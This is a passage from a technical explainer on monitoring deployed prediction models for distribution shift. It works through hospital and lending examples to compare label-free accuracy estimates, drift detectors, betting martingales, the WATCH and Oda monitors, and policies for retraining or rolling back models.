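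They then created label shift in ten data sets by changing how common each outcome was, and concept drift by swapping the outcome labels while leaving the inputs unchanged. The table gives CALD's ROC AUC for distinguishing changed batches from ordinary ones in four of the data sets.

| Data set | No change | Label shift | Concept drift | Accuracy lost to concept drift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
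| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 |
| Credit Default | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 67 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 |

In nine of the ten data sets, the score under concept drift was within 0.03 of the score with no change, while accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. The exception was Covertype, where the sampling procedure had slightly altered the inputs as a side effect of the relabelling, and CALD detected that alteration.

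CALD detected label shift well in seven data sets, with scores from 0.92 to 1.00. It missed the shift in Bank Marketing and in a data set on diabetes patients, where cases with different outcomes have similar inputs, so changing the outcome rate hardly changes P(X). The monitor often raised an alarm for label shift, which had little effect on accuracy, but almost never for the change that severely reduced it.

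The researchers ran each setting with only two random seeds, but more runs could not have changed the result for concept drift, because the inputs were identical by design.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some monitoring software estimates a model's current accuracy without any new outcomes. Confidence-based estimation uses the model's own probabilities:

1. Check on labelled pre-shock cases that the model is calibrated.
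2. For each new case, calculate the chance that the model's answer is wrong. With a cut-off of 0.5, this is 1 − p if the predicted probability p is above the cut-off and p if it is below.
3. Average these chances over all new cases.

The hospital's model gives an expected error of 0.2 for each younger patient and 0.4 for each older one. In shock A, the estimated error rate is 0.925 × 0.2 + 0.075 × 0.4 = 21.5%, which equals the true rate. In shock B, the age mix has not changed, so the estimate is still 26%, but the true rate is 35%.

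Importance weighting instead averages the model's errors on labelled pre-shock cases, weighting each case by the density ratio. Dive into Deep Learning recommends capping the weights so that a few cases cannot dominate the average. In shock B every weight is 1, so this estimate is also 26%.

| Error rate | Shock A | Shock B | Both shocks | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 21.5% | 35% | 23.75% | 23.7% |
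| Confidence-based estimate | 21.5% | 26% | 21.5% | 25.3% |
| Importance-weighted estimate | 21.5% | 26% | 21.5% | 25.3% |

Both methods apply the old P(Y|X) to the new inputs. They therefore assume that the admission rate for each age group has not changed, which is what the analyst wants to check, and so they detect no loss in shock B. Their agreement does not support this assumption, because both rely on it. They give the same figures here because the model is calibrated for each age group. In shock A, importance weighting would work even if the model were badly calibrated, but it needs the inputs in the two windows to overlap.

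*FMMO* (2026), which proposes a monitoring framework, says a key limitation of confidence-based estimation is that it relies on predicted scores instead of true labels. Solozobov calls the method circular because it depends on calibration that concept drift destroys, and says that under concept drift it typically overestimates performance. It overestimates performance in shock B but slightly underestimates it in the label shift.

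Confidence can still help distinguish harmless input changes from harmful ones. When Nguyen and colleagues required a fall in the model's confidence as well as the usual alarm, the average share of harmless shifts that raised no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while the detection rate for harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. But if a model is overconfident, this requirement would suppress true alarms. On the Bank Marketing dataset, by contrast, confidence fell sharply although accuracy had fallen by only 4.4 points.

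In practice, the methods can also miss a decline. Leest and colleagues followed a churn model for twelve weeks, and even their own estimate, which allows for known recording faults, missed a sharp deterioration in week 8. They did not establish the cause.

A mobile operator's churn model in *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) lost much of its precision from one period to the next, while its recall hardly changed. Neither the PSI nor the number of missing values explained the drop. A fall in churn could produce this pattern, because precision depends on how common churn is and recall does not. The operator needed true outcomes even to detect the drop.

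### What an extra assumption buys

If P(X) has changed, an assumption about the kind of change can make accuracy estimable without labels. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose one called sparse joint shift. The outcome and a few inputs, X_I, may change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining inputs must stay the same among cases that share those few inputs and the outcome:

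P(other inputs | X_I, Y) stays fixed

Label shift is the special case in which X_I is empty.

Suppose the hospital also records whether a blood test is abnormal. Before the shock, the test is abnormal for 80% of the older patients it admits and 20% of those it sends home. With an admission rate of 60%, that makes 56% of all older patients. After the shock, the share drops to 38%. If the 80% and 20% still hold, the new admission rate a must satisfy

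0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.38

so a is 30%. The hospital has detected concept drift among older patients, and measured it, without a single new outcome.

This inference is right if fewer older patients are now ill enough to need a bed. It fails in shock B, where the patients are the same and only the admission rule has changed. The test would still be abnormal for 56% of older patients, so the equation would give the old admission rate of 60%. The new rule breaks the assumption, because the 80% and 20% can't both still hold when the hospital admits half as many of the same patients.

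The calculation also requires the blood test to distinguish the two outcomes. If the test were abnormal equally often among patients admitted and patients sent home, any admission rate would fit the data. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, which implies that only a small number of inputs can change, because the method needs enough stable ones.

The SEES software estimates a model's accuracy on new data without being told which inputs have changed. It reweights the old cases to match the new input distribution, using weights that depend on the outcome and a few inputs. In one test, researchers resampled COVID-19 test records so that the positive rate rose from 40% to 80% among older people and from 40% to 50% among younger ones. A prediction model's accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a loss of 16.7 points, while a method that assumes covariate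 shift estimated 1.6 and one that assumes label shift estimated 26.3.

That shift satisfied the assumption by design. On real differences between US states in employment data, both versions of SEES typically misestimated the change in accuracy by about 3 points, and each of the older methods by 5.2. On insurance data from different years, the two versions were off by 1.7 and 2.2 points and the label-shift method by 2.1, so the more general assumption helped little or not at all there. An analyst who uses any of these methods needs a reason from outside the data to believe its assumption, such as knowing that the admission rule has not changed.

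### Changes in feature attributions

A feature attribution method, such as SHAP, divides each prediction among the inputs, for example by attributing most of a patient's predicted risk to age. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares the attributions for new cases with those for training cases and calls a difference "explanation shift". This can show whether a change in the inputs affects what the model does, since an input that the model ignores may change greatly without altering any attribution.

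Attributions describe the model, which is the same as before the shock, and calculating them involves no new outcomes. A change in attributions therefore comes from a change in the inputs and is not evidence that an input's relation to the outcome has changed. In shock B, age has the same attributions as before even though older patients' admission rate has halved. An analyst could refit the model and compare the new attributions with the old, but refitting requires post-shock labels.

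### A loss of precision that the monitors missed

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated a plausible change in P(Y|X). They started from a survey on mental health in technology companies and a boosted decision tree model that predicts who has sought treatment. They fitted a causal simulator to the survey, then used it to gradually weaken one link. In the simulation, employees still report that their mental health interferes with their work, but those who report this become less likely to seek treatment.

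As the link weakened to half its original strength over 20 steps, the model's precision dropped from 0.78 to below 0.70. KS tests on the model's three most important inputs never gave a significant result, and neither did a monitor for changes in combinations of inputs. A third monitor, which raised an alarm whenever the Jensen–Shannon divergence of any of the 22 inputs exceeded 0.1, did so at 14 of the 21 points measured, including two of the first five, when the link had hardly weakened. The simulator had not changed the inputs, so these alarms were chance results of testing many inputs on samples of 500. An analyst who trusted them would have diagnosed covariate shift when the change was pure concept drift.

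The researchers also asked how soon they would have detected the problem from true outcomes. They assumed 300 cases a day, which made each step about 1.7 days long. They also assumed that an alarm would go off when precision was more than 0.05 below its starting value.

| Label delay | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | step 6, after about 10 days |
| One week | step 10, after about 17 days |
| One month | none within the 20 steps |
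| One year | none within the 20 steps |

The last two rows partly reflect the length of the simulation, which covered only about 34 days. In a longer run, the labels that set off the alarm at step 6 would still set it off, after about 40 days with a one-month delay and just over a year with a one-year delay. The alarm at step 6 may have been due to chance, because precision was back within the limit at the next step, and with no delay the alarm became continuous only from step 10.

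Lafrance and colleagues propose running such simulations before deployment to find which relations a model depends on most. They weakened the links for the five inputs with the largest SHAP attributions, one at a time. Only weakening the link for work interference pushed precision below 0.70 for three steps in a row. They conclude that a high attribution does not by itself mean that a model is vulnerable, although work interference also had the largest attribution, about six times that of the next input. A hospital could use such a test to decide which outcomes to collect first after a shock.

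### Labelling a small sample

Collecting some outcomes by hand is often the quickest way to get evidence about P(Y|X). The hospital's central records may be a month late, but a clerk can look up what happened to 200 patients in a day or two.

Choosing those patients entirely at random is an inefficient use of the clerk's time. Suppose shocks A and B have both happened, so only 75 of 1,000 arrivals are older. A random sample of 200 would include about 15 older patients, too few to reliably detect the fall in their admission rate from 60% to 30%. If the original 60% rate is known precisely, about 27 older patients give a 90% chance of detecting that fall. The same chance of detecting a fall to 50% would require about 256.

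The clerk should therefore look up all 75 older patients and a random 125 of the 925 younger ones. When the model has many inputs, a domain classifier can define the groups. Most of the labeled cases should be of kinds that occur reasonably often in both windows, because only these have earlier cases to compare with. A smaller number should be new kinds of case, for which the hospital has no other evidence about the model's accuracy. The clerk has to choose randomly within each group, because picking patients whose files are easy to find might produce a sample with too many short visits.

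A sample like this is suitable for comparing admission rates within groups, but its overall error rate is misleading. The model is wrong about 70% of older patients and 20% of younger ones, which gives about 77.5 errors among the 200, or 39%. To correct this, the analyst weights each patient by the inverse of the chance of being chosen, which means 1 for older patients and 7.4 for younger ones:

(75 × 0.7 × 1 + 125 × 0.2 × 7.4) / 1,000 = 23.75%

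This is the true error rate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests the same weighting correction on a system that checks some of its decisions and uses the results to reset its confidence threshold. After a change in the labels, the correction reduced by 17.9 percentage points the share of periods in which the system performed below the promised level.

### Early proxies for the outcome

An organisation may also observe an early sign of the outcome, such as a missed first payment on a loan that could later default. Solozobov lists seven kinds of indicator for use while labels are missing. Four (changes in scores, changes in inputs, model uncertainty and disagreement between models) are calculated from the inputs, so they have the limit described above. The others use information about how staff process cases, how outcomes accumulate over time, and automatic substitutes for the true label.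 Solozobov implemented only three of the seven and tested them on about 590,000 card transactions with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. The three together detected every change that involved the inputs but missed concept drift when the inputs were unchanged.

A proxy can reveal concept drift only if it records something that happens after the prediction. Let S be such a proxy. Then

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|S,X) P(S|X)

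The analyst can estimate P(S|X) early from the new data, but has to assume that P(Y|S,X), the relation between the proxy and the final outcome, is the same as before.

Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers miss their first payment. Half of these default, as do 2% of the rest, so the overall default rate is 6.8%. A payment holiday then cuts missed first payments to 4%. If each group still defaulted at its old rate, only 3.9% of borrowers would default. But if the holiday has only delayed defaults, the overall rate will still be 6.8%, and borrowers who did not miss their first payment will default more often than before.

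To check the proxy, the bank can treat S as one more input and test for concept drift on the first post-shock loans with final outcomes, or on a small sample that staff investigate individually. If the default rate has changed among borrowers with the same inputs and payment record, the proxy no longer relates to default as it did before the shock. The earliest post-shock loans may come from an unusual period, so the bank should repeat the check as later loans mature.

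### Combining few labels with many predictions

A small labelled sample gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the error rate, while a label-free estimate has little noise but may be badly biased. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. An auxiliary model or formula provides a stand-in error for every case, and the labelled cases show how far the stand-in is from the truth:

estimated error = average stand-in error on unlabelled cases + (average true error − average stand-in error) on labelled cases

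If the hospital uses the confidence-based errors as the stand-in, the estimate for shock B averages 26% + (35% − 26%) = 35%. All the evidence of concept drift comes from the labelled cases. The unlabelled cases only reduce the noise, in this example by about as much as 17% more labels would.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns this estimate into an alarm. The method raises the alarm when a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began exceeds an upper bound on the error before deployment by more than a tolerance the user chooses. The lower bound accounts for repeated checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit.

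The guarantee needs some true labels at every step, independent draws, and a loss between 0 and 1. It holds whatever the quality of the stand-in, but the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same population. Month-old labels do not meet this condition just after a shock, so the hospital would still need the clerk. Because the alarm uses an average over the whole monitoring period, a long period of good performance can also mask a sudden decline. After a known shock, the hospital should restart the average from the date of the event.

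In one experiment, researchers monitored an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the images. Each step provided one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones, and a larger network supplied the stand-in labels. The average error crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labels raised one at about step 800. A method without labels raised none. Using the unlabelled images shortened the delay by about a fifth. The settings allowed a false alarm in up to a quarter of runs.

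The experiment added noise to pictures, which changes the input but not the correct answer. It therefore did not test the method on pure concept drift, although the guarantee covers it. The alarm shows only that the error has risen. To find out why, the analyst has to compare the labelled cases with similar cases from before the shock.

### Outcomes seen only for approved cases

For some cases the outcome never arrives. A bank's records, for example, show only P(Y | X, approved). For all applicants with inputs X, the default rate is

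P(Y|X) = P(Y | X, approved) P(approved | X) + P(Y | X, rejected) P(rejected | X)

and the bank has no data on P(Y | X, rejected).

In the earlier example, half of the applicants at a certain income have secure jobs. A recession doubles everyone's risk, the bank starts to reject applicants with insecure jobs, and the recorded default rate falls from 15% to 10%. Since the rejected half could have any default rate from 0% to 100%, the true rate for all applicants is between 5% and 55%. That range includes both the old rate of 15% and the actual new rate of 30%, so the bank cannot tell from these records whether risk has risen, even if it waits for more of them.

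The bank can learn more by comparing only applicants it would approve under both policies. If it recorded job security before the recession, it can see that the default rate among people with secure jobs has risen from 5% to 10%. This establishes concept drift for that group, provided the new policy did not also select among them on something the bank did not record. The comparison gives no information about the people the bank now rejects.

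The bank can learn about the applicants it would otherwise reject by approving a small random share of them, say 5%. Of 1,000 applicants at this income, it then approves all 500 with secure jobs and 25 of the 500 with insecure jobs. About 50 of the approved applicants with secure jobs default, as do 12 or 13 of those with insecure jobs. Each of the 25 represents 20 applicants with insecure jobs, so the estimated default rate is (50 + 12.5 × 20) / 1,000 = 30%. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, mostly because there are so few random approvals, but it is small enough to distinguish 30% from the old 15%.

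These approvals lead to a dozen defaults and may leave some borrowers with debts they can't repay. A hospital could not withhold necessary care for the same purpose, though it could ask senior doctors to review a random sample of its decisions. The bank might also look up rejected applicants who borrowed elsewhere, but they are probably safer than other rejected applicants because another lender accepted them.

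An approval policy can also change later data by changing how people behave. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with higher repayment rates than sneakers. Once the lender approves people on that basis, everyone starts to wear Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy, and the default rate among Oxford wearers rises. If a bank tightens its rules after a shock, some of the concept drift it later finds may therefore come from applicants responding to the new rules.

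## Monitoring that names the type of change as data arrive

The tests described so far compare two fixed windows on either side of a known date. A hospital that uses its model every day also needs a monitor, a program that checks new cases as they come in and raises an alarm when something has changed. The date of the next shock is not known in advance, and staff can respond better to an alarm that indicates the type of change.

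### Detectors that track errors

Many monitors follow the deployed model's error rate. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) keeps a running error rate p over the i cases so far, with a standard deviation of

s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

DDM also stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift when the sum reaches p_min + 3s_min (Bayram et al.).

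Suppose the hospital's model was wrong for 26% of 1,000 patients before shock B and is wrong for 35% afterwards. Then s_min is 1.4 percentage points, and DDM declares drift when p + s reaches 30.2%. This takes about 500 patients after the shock, because the running error rate still includes the first 1,000. With 10,000 patients before the shock, it would take about 1,100. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) also notes that DDM can become insensitive over long periods because it averages all errors since the last drift.

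ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors. It splits the window at many points into an older and a newer part and compares their error rates. If any difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the older part. It sets the threshold for this decision as if the error rate were as noisy as possible, so it may be slow to detect a modest rise.

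The Page–Hinkley test scores each wrong prediction as 1 and each right prediction as 0. It subtracts the average score so far and a small allowance from each new score, then adds the result to a running total. The total drifts downwards while the error rate is stable and climbs after the rate rises. The test raises an alarm when the total is more than a set amount above its lowest point.

All three detectors need outcomes soon after the predictions, and none can show why the error rate rose. They are designed to detect a rise in the error rate, or in ADWIN's case any change in it, but the hospital's earlier figures show that such changes are a poor guide to concept drift.

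| Event | Error rate (26% before) | Has P(Y\|X) changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients come to make up 60% of arrivals | 32% | no |
| Shock B | 35% | yes |
| Shocks A and B together | 23.75% | yes |
| Hospital admits 80% of older patients instead of 60% | 20% | yes |

DDM would eventually raise an alarm for the first two events, only one of which is concept drift, and would miss the last two. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) describes an artificial drift that error-based detectors miss because it leaves the old model's error rate unchanged, even though retraining would improve accuracy. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) add that such detectors may be unable to distinguish corrupted inputs from concept drift.

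### Why daily testing causes false alarms

The hospital could instead run a conditional two-sample test every day. But if each day's test uses new patients and has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. If each test also includes patients from earlier days, the results are correlated and the chance grows more slowly, but it still approaches 100% as testing continues indefinitely.

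A Bonferroni correction would require the hospital to decide in advance how many tests to run. For one year of daily tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.00014 to count as significant, and the guarantee would cover only that year.

Betting gives a guarantee with no end date. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler suspects that the admission rate for older patients has fallen from 60% to 30%. Each time the hospital admits an older patient, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Each time it sends one home, the factor is 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75. If the rate is still 60%, the average factor is

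0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.75 = 1

so the bet is fair, and the gambler cannot expect to gain from it. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is a martingale.

The hospital raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold c. Suppose nothing has changed, and let q be the chance that the wealth ever reaches c. A gambler who stops on reaching c has an average wealth of at least q × c. No stopping rule can raise the average wealth above 1 in a fair game that starts at 1 and never goes below zero, so q is at most 1/c. This is Ville's inequality. With c = 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however often the hospital checks.

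The gambler also detects real change quickly. After shock B, the gambler's wealth typically grows by about 20% with each older patient and reaches 100 after about 25 of them, or 84 arrivals in total.

#### Late shocks

A fair bet still loses money in a typical run, because a few lucky runs account for much of the average. While the admission rate is 60%, the gambler's wealth typically shrinks by about 17% with each older patient. If the shock comes after 100 older patients, the gambler needs about 105 more older patients to get back to the starting wealth of 1 before the evidence can start to build towards 100.

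Real monitors use more carefully chosen bets, but they have a milder form of the same problem. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) tested an existing martingale on simulated scores whose average moved by one standard deviation. The median detection delay was 24 cases when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 unchanged cases.

One proposed method divides the initial wealth among many gamblers who start betting at different times. Each gambler keeps their share in cash until they start, so the one who starts just after the shock has lost nothing. When the shift came after 4,000 unchanged cases, this method detected 90% of shifts within 72 cases, while the existing method needed 245. Its detection delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and Liu and colleagues prove that no method with a permanent limit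 on false alarms can avoid this.

The method monitors a score calculated from the inputs, so an alarm does not prove concept drift. But the idea also works for bets on outcomes. If the hospital knows the date of a shock, it can start a new gambler on that day, using a share of wealth it set aside in advance.

Some monitors use a weaker guarantee, which limits only the average rate of false alarms. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, for example, in effect adds a new gambler with one unit of wealth at every case, and raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 cases. A false alarm will normally happen eventually, but the procedure does not have to become less sensitive over time.

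### WATCH and its two alarms

The gambler in the example knew the old admission rate and guessed the new one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a bet that works with any predictive model. Each case gets a score for how badly the prediction fits the outcome, such as the absolute difference between them. The new case is pooled with a set of earlier labelled cases, and its conformal p-value is the share of scores in the pool that are at least as large as its own, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If the model's errors have grown, small p-values become more common.

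For each p-value, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, the gambler bets on small p-values, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. With ε = 0 there is no bet. WATCH spreads the wealth over all three options and moves some of it between them as cases arrive.

An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm for any change that affects the scores, including harmless covariate shift. WATCH therefore weights the earlier cases by the density ratio, which a classifier estimates and updates as new cases arrive. The gambler then bets against the claim that P(Y|X) has not changed and the estimated density ratio is correct. An alarm is evidence that at least one of these conditions is false. The 1/c bound on false alarms also assumes both conditions, so poor weights can cause more false alarms than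 it allows.

A second martingale monitors the inputs alone, using a score based on each new case's distance from its nearest neighbours among earlier cases. WATCH starts applying the weights when this input monitor passes a threshold. Prinster and colleagues then combine the two monitors to make a diagnosis.

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| no alarm | no alarm | no change detected |
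| alarm | no alarm | mild covariate shift |
| no alarm | alarm | concept drift |
| alarm | alarm | extreme covariate shift |

Extreme covariate shift here means that many new cases are unlike anything in the earlier data, so no weighting can make the old data resemble the new.

They tested mild shift on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of healthcare use and costs. They fed the monitors 3,000 cases one at a time and changed the mix of inputs after the 500th. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true outcome at least 90% of the time, so the change did no harm. Averaged over 200 repetitions, the ordinary martingale crossed its alarm threshold, but the weighted one did not.

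With concept drift introduced into the same survey, the weighted martingale took 116 cases on average to detect it. The ordinary martingale took 115, so the weighting caused almost no delay. An earlier method, which directly tracks how often the intervals miss the true outcome, took 537.

Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory after publication. They had claimed that the weighted p-values were independent under the null whenever the weights were correct, but later found a counterexample with three observations. They added the condition that each case may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. The covariate-shift setting in their experiments meets this condition, so the results still hold.

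#### When both parts change

The rule in the last row of the table is unsafe after a large shock. Suppose shocks A and B hit the hospital together. The input monitor raises an alarm because fewer older patients come. If the main monitor also raises an alarm, the hospital will diagnose extreme covariate shift. But the shift in age is not extreme, because older patients still make up 7.5% of arrivals and the earlier records contain plenty of them. The new admission rule caused the main monitor's alarm, and the hospital would miss it.

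The hospital may also wait a long time for that second alarm. Suppose the score is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. After weighting for age, the expected error rate is 21.5% and the actual rate is 23.75%. Even a gambler who knew both figures would need about 3,100 arrivals on average to reach a wealth of 100. Until then, only the input alarm is on, and the hospital will believe it has a mild covariate shift.

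The earlier bet, which uses only older patients, would still need about 25 of them, which means 334 arrivals overall at their reduced share. A hospital with a few important groups can therefore gain a lot by monitoring each one separately. With two groups, a threshold of 200 for each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 1%.

When both alarms go off, the analyst should test for concept drift among the cases that overlap instead of accepting the automatic diagnosis.

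### Oda's two statistics and three verdicts

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measures the two changes separately. The method uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Z record which of two equally large windows a case comes from. Without any other information, the uncertainty about Z is ln 2, or about 0.693. The information that the inputs and outcome together give about Z splits exactly into two parts:

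I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The first part is how much the inputs reveal about the window, so it is zero if P(X) has not changed. The second is how much more the outcome reveals about the window once the inputs are known, so it is zero if P(Y|X) has not changed, even if P(X) has changed a lot.

The monitor estimates both parts with two domain classifiers. One receives only the inputs, and the other receives the inputs and the outcome. Let L₁ and L₂ be their average log losses on held-out cases, where the log loss of a case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct window. Then

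I(Z; X) ≈ ln 2 − L₁

I(Z; Y | X) ≈ L₁ − L₂

With perfect classifiers and unlimited data, the hospital would get the following values.

| | I(Z; X) | I(Z; Y \| X) |
|---|---|---|
| Shock A | 0.044 | 0 |
| Shock B | 0 | 0.014 |
| Both shocks | 0.044 | 0.006 |
| Label shift | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The second statistic is small even for shock B, which halves the admission rate for older patients. The hospital admits some older patients under either rule, so a single admission is weak evidence of which window the patient came from. The statistic reaches its maximum of ln 2 only if the inputs fully determine the outcome and the outcome changes for every case. Monitoring therefore needs large samples when outcomes are hard to predict.

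Oda's monitor compares a reference window with a sliding window of recent cases and gives one of three verdicts:

- "Real" means that the second statistic is significantly above zero and above a minimum size.
- "Virtual" means that only the first statistic has passed its threshold.
- "Incomparable" means that the first statistic is above 0.9 × ln 2, or about 0.624.

The third verdict is necessary because the two parts cannot add up to more than ln 2:

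I(Z; Y | X) ≤ ln 2 − I(Z; X)

Suppose all patients were older before a shock and younger after it. The window can then be determined from age alone, so the outcome adds no information. The second statistic is zero, and it would be zero even if the hospital had stopped admitting anyone. A monitor with only two possible results would report virtual drift, implying that P(Y|X) had not changed, although no data could confirm this. At Oda's limit, the second statistic is at most 0.069.

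Oda also excludes inputs that track the calendar, which would push every comparison over this limit.

If both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed, the verdict is "real" as long as the second statistic is large enough to detect. This is better than WATCH's rule for the combined shock because the hospital learns that outcomes have changed. The verdict omits the change in the age mix, but the first statistic still shows it.

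The verdict can change when outcomes arrive late. In one of Oda's experiments, delaying the labels by 1,000 cases delayed the detection of concept drift by the same amount but did not affect the detection of covariate shift. After a combined shock, the hospital could therefore get a verdict of "virtual" first and "real" later.

#### How weak classifiers affect the verdict

Errors in the two classifiers affect the second statistic in opposite directions. If the classifier that receives only the inputs is poor, L₁ is too high, which can create false evidence of concept drift. If the classifier that also receives the outcome is poor, L₂ is too high, which can hide real drift.

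Oda's companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, gives an example of false evidence from a simulation in which the inputs became more spread out while P(Y|X) stayed the same. A linear classifier cannot use a change in spread, but the outcome happened to carry that information, so adding it improved the classifier's predictions. As a result, the second statistic came out at 0.024 when its true value was zero, a larger value than shock B would produce. The false signal disappeared with a more flexible classifier.

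An analyst who gets a "real" verdict should therefore try to improve the classifier that uses only the inputs and check whether the verdict holds. After a "virtual" verdict, the analyst should do the same with the classifier that also uses the outcome.

### Testing the monitors against each other

Oda compared the two-statistic monitor with six others on artificial streams of 20,000 cases, using ten random seeds per stream type. Three of the four types changed after case 10,000. In SEA, the threshold separating the two outcomes moved; in STAGGER, a new rule determined the outcome; and in the third, only the inputs changed. The fourth type had no change.

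The other monitors were the three error-based detectors; EDDM, a variant of DDM that tracks the distance between errors; D3, a domain classifier that uses only the inputs; and WATCH. The table gives the results at default settings, with delays measured in cases.

| Monitor | False alarms | Missed changes | Delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
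| EDDM | 100% | none scored | none scored |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | all concept drift | 1,000 |
| WATCH | 20% | 60% of SEA | 34–5,506 |
| Oda's monitor | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

Oda's monitor also identified the type of change correctly every time, and WATCH did so for every change it detected. The error-based detectors don't identify the type, and the usual response to their alarms is to retrain, which was wrong for the covariate shift.

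Oda then adjusted the detectors' thresholds to eliminate false alarms on separate unchanged streams. No setting achieved this for DDM or EDDM. Page–Hinkley needed such a high threshold that it missed every SEA drift, and ADWIN missed 60% of them. All the detectors whose false alarms could be eliminated on the unchanged streams still raised alarms for pure covariate shift.

WATCH was much faster when the change was large, because it updates its evidence after every case instead of waiting for a block. It detected STAGGER drift within 34 to 51 cases and covariate shift within 55 to 103. But it missed three of five SEA drifts and gave false alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every threshold up to 10,000.

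Oda attributes these false alarms to unstable density-ratio weights, but the alarm rule may also have contributed. Oda's version of WATCH used CUSUM, a relative of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure that also guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms. With a threshold of 10,000, a false alarm within 20,000 cases would not violate that guarantee.

Oda acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Oda re-implemented WATCH and ran it under a protocol designed for the new monitor, and Prinster and colleagues might have chosen other scores or settings. WATCH also adapts a model's prediction intervals to mild shifts, which the benchmark did not score.

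The streams were easier to diagnose than many shocks. Each changed stream had only one type of change, so the benchmark did not test the combined case that causes trouble for WATCH's rule. The streams also never came near the limit for "incomparable". Moving that limit to 0.8 or 0.95 of ln 2 did not change any verdict, so the benchmark provides no evidence about where the limit should be. Zero false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

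One real data set, INSECTS, did include combined changes. It contains sensor recordings of flying insects at different temperatures, with five documented change points. At each change point, the first statistic was between 0.26 and 0.31 and the second between 0.13 and 0.24. When an earlier temperature returned, the second statistic between the matching periods was at most 0.03. A monitor that stores old windows could use such a match to restore an old model.

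The monitor in the table repeats its test on every block, so it has no guarantee against false alarms over time. Oda found that this matters most for changes close to the threshold. Repeated testing led to a firm verdict in 63% of these runs, split almost evenly between the two actions. A second version bets on the difference between the two classifiers' losses, and its guarantee against false alarms holds over time. It gave no false alarms and took about 20% longer to detect changes.

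### Choosing a response

Waiting for a diagnosis is worthwhile only if it leads to a better decision, so Oda compared policies on the same streams. One never retrained the model, another retrained it after every alarm using 2,000 new labels each time, and a third retrained it only after a "real" verdict.

| Policy | Accuracy, SEA | Accuracy, STAGGER | Accuracy, covariate shift | Labels used, covariate shift |
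|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 86.7% | 60.4% | 89.4% | 0 |
| Retrain after every alarm | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 2,000 |
| Retrain after "real" only | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 0 |

After covariate shift, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Both policies retrained after real concept drift, so diagnosing the type of change helped only by saving those labels after covariate shift.

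The saving depends on the kind of covariate shift. Oda's model still predicted well for the new mix of inputs, but retraining may greatly improve a model that is too simple or that faces unfamiliar cases. After a "virtual" verdict, a team should therefore check the model's accuracy on the cases that have become more common before deciding not to retrain.

#### Retraining, alerting and rolling back

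Retraining is risky because the new labels may be incomplete, the alarm may be due to corrupted data, or the new model may be worse than the old one. Sadeghian and colleagues propose a policy that also allows for alerting a person while the old model stays in use, and for rolling back to the old model after a failed update.

1. Retrain only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the labels in the planned training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.
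2. If there is an alarm but one of the other conditions fails, alert a person and keep the old model.
3. After retraining, use the new model for 20% of cases, then for all of them, while the old model continues to make predictions in the background.
4. Roll back if the new model does clearly worse than the old one, does worse than always predicting the most common outcome, or receives corrupted inputs.
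5. After a rollback due to corruption, do not retrain until the inputs are clean again or a time limit has passed.

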